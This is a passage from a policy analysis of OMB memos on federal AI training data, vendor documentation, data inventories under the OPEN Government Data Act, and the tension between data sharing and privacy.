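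Other commenters wanted fuller records. Some asked for provenance documents to include any licenses the developer had obtained for training material. Others wanted agencies to record how data was acquired, processed, stored and secured, so that auditors could follow it. Still others wanted agencies to publish the training data itself.

OMB kept the checks on vendor data, saying research had shown that flawed training data significantly affects how AI performs later. It thought "sufficient descriptive information" already met the request for summaries. It required records of provenance and preparation but left procurement and security records to existing rules. The final memo did not mention licenses. OMB declined to require publication because other laws limit what agencies can release.

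The case for checking outputs is strongest for large general-purpose models. An agency can learn little about how such a model will handle a benefit claim from a list of the web pages it was trained on, and much more by testing it on real claims. Under either memo, agencies without access to the underlying data can still run such tests by querying the AI or by giving the vendor test data.

However, output tests can miss the problem in cases like the fraud model. If the agency judges the model against its investigators' past decisions, the model will look accurate because it has learned their habits. To notice this, someone has to examine how the agency produced the records. Input checks therefore seem much more valuable for an agency's own fine-tuning data than for the vendor's data, and the commenters' second alternative made roughly the same distinction.

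OMB did not adopt that line in either memo, but M-25-21 comes close to their first alternative by calling for a summary of the data and its fitness for purpose.

Commenters also disagreed about demographic data. An agency needs to know people's race, sex or age to measure whether AI works worse for some groups, but it often lacks this information. Some commenters said the Paperwork Reduction Act would make the data hard to obtain, because it requires agencies to get clearance before collecting information from the public. They also wanted OMB to ease its privacy guidance so that agencies could link demographic data to individual records. Others opposed any expanded duty to collect such data, arguing that agencies should hold as little personal information as possible and might use the data for other purposes.

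OMB said that changes to the paperwork and privacy rules were beyond the scope of M-24-10, and that it had focused the memo on data agencies could readily access. M-24-10 still required agencies to test for disparities across demographic groups, but did not explain how an agency with no demographic data should do so. M-25-21 removes the test. An agency whose records omit race has no data on race to describe, although its model may still treat racial groups differently through proxies.

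### Vendor documents for language models

M-26-04, OMB's December 2025 memo on buying large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), requires an agency seeking to buy one to ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, user resources, a way to give feedback, and "model, system, and/or data cards". Developers use these cards to summarize matters such as training, known risks and test scores. M-24-10 had only recommended obtaining them. The new requirement applies however the agency plans to use the model, so it covers many systems that are not high-impact.

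Asking vendors for documentation cards may produce little information about data. OMB acknowledges that vendors seldom produce all three kinds of card, and the "and/or" in its wording means a model card may be enough. OMB also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, compelling vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds.

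The documents are mainly meant to show that a model is truthful and ideologically neutral, as President Trump required in a July 2025 order. Agencies may ask for more, including the results of bias evaluations, but OMB's example of one is a test on political topics. A vendor could meet all these requests without showing that its training data suits benefit claims. If the fraud model is a conventional classifier rather than a language model, the agency may not have to ask for these documents.

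Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies. They should amend existing contracts, "to the extent practicable", before exercising an option to extend them. Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism also applies to data, since a card contains what its developer chose to report.

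### What agencies have done

Neither memo requires agencies to publish their impact assessments, so outsiders can rarely see how an agency judged its data. For example, the Department of Labor has created an impact assessment form, but Langevin notes that the assessment itself does not appear to be public.

The main public evidence is the annual inventory of AI use cases. Starting with the 2024 inventory, OMB required agencies to identify rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses and report on their risks, including the risk of inequitable outcomes. The 2024 inventory listed more than 2,000 uses across the government. Friedler and Selbst were unsure whether this risk reporting would continue under M-25-21. Some agencies have continued it through new inventory fields for the minimum practices.

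After the April 3, 2026 deadline, a reporting team asked 28 agencies how they had complied. The results, in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, were uneven:

- The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage.
- NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete.
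- The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements.
- The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had posted no updated inventory and did not respond.

The Veterans Affairs entries are the most complete, but a filled-in field shows only that the agency reports having done an assessment, not whether the data was good. The missing departments matter more because they include some of the heaviest users of AI in law enforcement and health.

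Waivers have been rare. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, where the chief AI officer waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department did not classify the tool as high-impact, so the waiver was probably unnecessary.

Agencies have more often avoided the requirements through reclassification. The Department of Energy moved two Microsoft Copilot tools out of the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These decisions may well be right, since office assistants and filing systems are seldom used to decide anyone's benefits. But reclassification removes the data check and all the other required practices, while a waiver requires a published justification and leaves the other practices in place.

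The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses. Its inspector general later called for better classifications, but that does not prove the agency missed one. If the agency did miss one, nobody there had to check the system's data or sign off on its risk.

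## Inventorying, sharing and protecting data used for AI

The duties to inventory and share data apply to all the AI that the memos cover, including systems that an agency decides are not high-impact. In M-24-10, OMB pushed agencies to share with the public as well as with one another, while M-25-21 mostly promotes sharing inside government. Most of the binding rules on data, though, come from the OPEN Government Data Act and M-25-05, OMB's January 2025 guidance on the act. Those rules did not change when M-25-21 replaced M-24-10.

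### What agencies must share

In M-24-10, OMB told agencies that they "must share their AI code, models, and data" in a way that helped other agencies and the public reuse them. OMB was more cautious in its specific rule on data, which described data used to develop and test AI as "likely" to be a data asset and required agencies to release it publicly if the OPEN Government Data Act required it.

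Under M-25-21, the same data "may" be a data asset. Agencies must list it in their comprehensive data inventories if the act and M-25-05 require it, and they must prioritize sharing code, models and data across government. The passage on AI data no longer requires agencies to release it to the public, but the Chief AI Officer must still ensure that the agency appropriately releases it.

M-25-21 dropped the release duty in M-24-10, but this didn't change what agencies had to release, because the duty applied only where the act already required release. The change from "likely" to "may" could matter if staff take it as permission to assume that their training data isn't a data asset. The new wording may also just be more accurate, because M-25-05 had by then defined data assets in a way that excludes some AI data.

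M-24-10 also made three recommendations that M-25-21 omits. If an agency could not release a whole project, it was to release what it could, such as the data used to evaluate a model that was itself unsafe to publish. The other two concerned access for outsiders and purchasing. M-25-05 has a rough equivalent of each for data, but not for code or models:

| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 | M-25-05 (data only) |
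|---|---|---|---|
| Partial release | Recommended where practicable | Not mentioned | Agencies should consider releasing the rest of a data asset when part of it must stay private |
| Controlled access for outsiders | Recommended where practicable, for example through the National AI Research Resource | Not mentioned | Agencies must state how people can request access to each data asset |
| Buying with release in mind | Encouraged | Not mentioned | Agencies should try to acquire data that is free of restrictions |

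M-25-21 loosened the rules for code and models more clearly. M-24-10 required agencies to share custom-developed code, including model weights, for any AI in active use, and to publish it as open source software. Under M-25-21, agencies must still share this code and the weights with other agencies, but must publish AI code only "where practicable". The sentence on publishing does not mention weights, so whether it covers them is unclear.

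Both memos allow the same four exceptions for code and models:

- A law or regulation restricts sharing.
- Sharing would create an identifiable risk to national security, confidentiality, privacy, or the public's rights or safety.
- A contract prevents it.
- Sharing would create an identifiable risk to the agency's own mission, operations or systems.

An agency that wants to withhold data has to find its grounds in the OPEN Government Data Act and M-25-05 instead.

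### How M-25-05 works

The process in OMB's *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025), the memo numbered M-25-05, has roughly five steps:

1. **Identify the data assets.** A collection counts if it is at least semi-structured and its contents belong together logically. A table of claims or a database of images would qualify. A database that an agency buys can count even if a private company owns the contents.
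2. **List them.** "To the maximum extent practicable", the inventory must include every data asset that the agency creates, collects, controls or maintains, whether public or not. Only assets on national security systems are exempt. Agencies must add new assets within 90 days and update the inventory at least once a year.
3. **Describe and publish the list.** Each entry follows a metadata schema, a fixed set of fields such as the title, the variables, the owner and any restrictions. Agencies post the inventory on their websites, and Data.gov, the government's public data catalog, collects it from there. They may redact details that they could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets anyone request agency records.
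4. **Decide what to release.** An asset is eligible if the law permits its release and the agency has already published it, must publish it, or would hand it over in response to a FOIA request. The agency then weighs the public interest against risks to security, privacy, intellectual property and contracts. When in doubt, it should release the data.
5. **Keep the data in usable form.** "Open by default" means that agencies must keep all data assets in open formats and public ones under an open license, with some exceptions. It does not mean that they must publish everything.

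The amount of AI data this covers depends on the kind of AI. The benefits agency with the fraud model would have to list its 200,000 past claims because they form a structured table. It could not publish the claimants' details, but it might be able to release the table without them.

If the same agency fine-tunes a chatbot on a folder of old letters, it could reasonably leave the letters out of the inventory, because M-25-05 gives agencies "reasonable discretion" to decide whether a collection is structured enough. The vendor's original training text also seems to fall outside the inventory if the agency never holds or controls it. The inventory therefore probably covers much of the data behind conventional models that agencies train on their own records, but very little of the data behind language models.

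Even when an inventory includes data used for AI, readers may not be able to identify it, because M-25-05 does not require a field showing that an agency used an asset for AI. The memo does let agencies prioritize such data when choosing which assets to review for release, as one of ten optional criteria. That criterion refers to M-24-10 "or other OMB guidance" on AI, so it still applies now that M-25-21 has replaced M-24-10.

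### The September 2026 deadline

Agencies had until September 30, 2026 to put all their data assets in the inventory, publish it, and convert the entries to a new metadata schema, DCAT-US 3.0. They had to meet the requirements on open formats, open licenses and public engagement by the same date.

DCAT-US 3.0 is the US version of an international standard for describing data sets in catalogs. It replaces a 2014 version and better handles links between related data sets. Kim and Marcum (2026), in *From Card Catalogs to AI*, compare its entries to library catalog cards, which helped readers find books because each card recorded the same kinds of facts in the same way.

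The new schema, DCAT-US 3.0, was late. OMB had given the Chief Data Officers Council and a council of statistical officials 180 days to update the schema, until July 2025. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs Data.gov, published it on May 1, 2026, as the council announced in *DCAT-US Schema 3.0 Is Published!* This left agencies five months to meet OMB's September deadline. That deadline appears to hold, because OMB set it specifically for DCAT-US 3.0, but an agency might argue that it has until May 2027, since M-25-05 also gives agencies a year to adapt whenever the schema changes.

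The council's 78-page *DCAT-US v3.0 Schema Implementation Guide* (2026) came out in late August, less than six weeks before the deadline. The non-binding guide recommends working in phases, starting with critical, heavily used or legally required data. FedScoop took this as an acknowledgment that many agencies would need longer. Kirsten Dalboe, the council's chair, said that inventorying every data asset by September 30 would "probably be very difficult" and that the work would probably never be finished, because there is always more data to catalog. Many agencies had previously cataloged little of their non-public data.

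Phasing the inventory makes sense for agencies whose data teams have shrunk, but it may mean that AI training data is inventoried late. The guide suggests that agencies start with "foundational" data that they own or collect, before the many versions that staff derive from it. A training set is usually a derived version, made by cleaning, labeling and combining original records. The guide's four example strategies for deciding what to inventory first are based on security, mission, access level and stakeholder demand, and none starts with data used for AI.

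Kim and Marcum, senior fellows at the Data Foundation, also doubted in July that every agency would meet the deadline. They reported that the departments of State, Agriculture, and Health and Human Services had begun implementation, and that most existing metadata would carry over to the new schema. They pointed out that Congress has never appropriated money specifically for the OPEN Government Data Act.

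Nobody seems to have published a government-wide count of the agencies that met the deadline. The nearest evidence concerns open data plans, which explain how agencies will meet their open data duties. These plans were due in July 2025, with updates at least annually. *State of the Evidence Act in 2026* (Ma et al., 2026) found that only six of the 24 CFO Act agencies had a current plan on October 27, 2026. Writing a plan is much less work than cataloging an entire department's data, so it seems unlikely that most of the other 18 had complete inventories, though some may just have failed to update an old plan.

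Smaller agencies can be as far along as larger ones. According to its *Open Data* page, the National Archives has inventoried all its public and non-public data assets and published its open data plan in August 2025, about a month after the due date.

Data.gov was not fully ready either. In November, its *DCAT-US 3 Schedule, Maintenance, and Release Plan* still scheduled support for the new schema in Data.gov's inventory tool for the winter of 2026/27.

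Data.gov checks only that an inventory's mandatory fields are present and correctly formatted. According to the guide, passing this check does not guarantee compliance with M-25-05, so counting the inventories on the site would not show which agencies have complied. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether an agency has left something out.

### Models that reveal their training data

An AI model can memorize parts of its training data, and a user may be able to extract them. An agency that shares a model may therefore disclose records it would not have released directly.

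In M-24-10, OMB recommended that agencies assess the risk of a model revealing its training data when deciding whether to share or release the model or its weights, and that they analyze each model specifically. M-25-21 recommends assessing the risk without tying it to a decision to share. This also covers a public chatbot, which can reveal personal details even if the agency never releases its weights. But M-25-21 drops the recommendation for a model-specific analysis, keeping only M-24-10's footnote explaining that the risk differs by model and that agencies should not assume a model is as sensitive as its training data.

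Neither memo requires the assessment. This seems to leave weak protection, because agencies must share custom-developed models in active use with other agencies unless an exception applies. The privacy exception applies when sharing creates an "identifiable risk", and an agency that hasn't tested its model for memorized records might fail to identify one. The chatbot trained on old letters could therefore end up at another agency with claimants' details in its weights, even if the letters never appeared in an inventory.

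### Contracts and the government's data

Agencies also give data to vendors, who may want to use it to improve products they sell to other customers. Both memos recommend that agencies treat their data, and improvements to it such as cleaning and labeling, as a critical asset and keep sufficient rights to both. Otherwise, if an agency wants to change vendors, the old vendor might control the labeled data the agency needs to train a replacement.

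M-24-10 recommended that agencies "consider" contract provisions to stop vendors from using federal information to train or improve their commercial products without express permission. M-25-21 is slightly firmer and recommends that contracts prevent such use.

The binding version of the limit on vendors' use of agency data is in M-25-22, the memo on buying AI that OMB issued on the same day as M-25-21. It requires contracts to permanently prohibit vendors from using non-public agency data, or the outputs the AI produces from it, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. This applies to contracts from solicitations issued since about October 2025, and to older contracts only when agencies renew or extend them, so some older contracts may still lack the term.

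The prohibition still allows vendors to train on data that the agency has published. If that data has an open license, the agency would have little basis to object, since the license lets anyone copy and adapt it.

### Openness against privacy

Making public data easy for AI to use is now one of the main arguments for openness. In the commentary *The Fed's 35-year open data bet*, Hart (2026) describes half the "friends" of FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, as computers and recommends the bank's response as a playbook for other agencies. Taka Ariga, now at the Data Foundation, told FedScoop that better metadata gives chatbots the context they need. In government data, for example, "CDC" can mean the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or "calculated date of confinement", a pregnancy's due date.

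Sharing data can threaten privacy even after an agency removes people's names. M-25-05 describes a "mosaic effect," in which a data set that is harmless alone can reveal who someone is when combined with other information. Before releasing data that might identify people, agencies must consider what other public data, from any source, could be combined with it. No agency can search everything that is public, and AI tools that easily link sources presumably make the risk harder to judge.

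The Congressional Research Service suggested in *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance* (2025) that Congress examine whether M-25-05 strikes the right balance. It noted that agencies may interpret the FOIA exemptions differently and asked how OMB would monitor consistency.

It also asked whether data could disappear from public view, since Data.gov mostly links to data on agencies' own sites. By October 2026, dataindex.us' *Federal Data Terminations Tracker* had 375 entries for data sets, parts of data sets and tools that the government had ended or removed since January 2025. Not every entry reflects a decision by the current administration to hide something. For example, the Energy Information Administration last published a report on petroleum storage capacity in May 2024, repeatedly postponed the next edition, and formally discontinued the report in February 2026. An agency can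 still comply with the inventory rules if it stops collecting data that people rely on.

The two sides can agree on the inventory itself. Dalboe told FedScoop that an agency can't protect or use data it doesn't know it has.

Sharing data within the government raises a different privacy problem. In March 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It directs agency heads, as far as the law allows, to give designated federal officials full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records, and to remove internal guidance that hinders sharing them. This access could help an agency catch someone who fraudulently reports one income to it and a different one to another agency.

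However, the balancing test in M-25-05 applies only when agencies distribute data outside the federal government. When one agency passes records to another, the main protection is the Privacy Act of 1974, which prohibits disclosing a person's records without their consent unless an exception applies. The shift in M-25-21 toward sharing within government therefore does not clearly improve privacy, because the shared records may include names, even though fewer people see them than if an agency published the data.

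It is also hard to check whether agencies respect the limits on internal access. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review of six agencies that had given system access to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. GAO could not determine how much access DOGE had or whether it had followed security rules, and two agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate.
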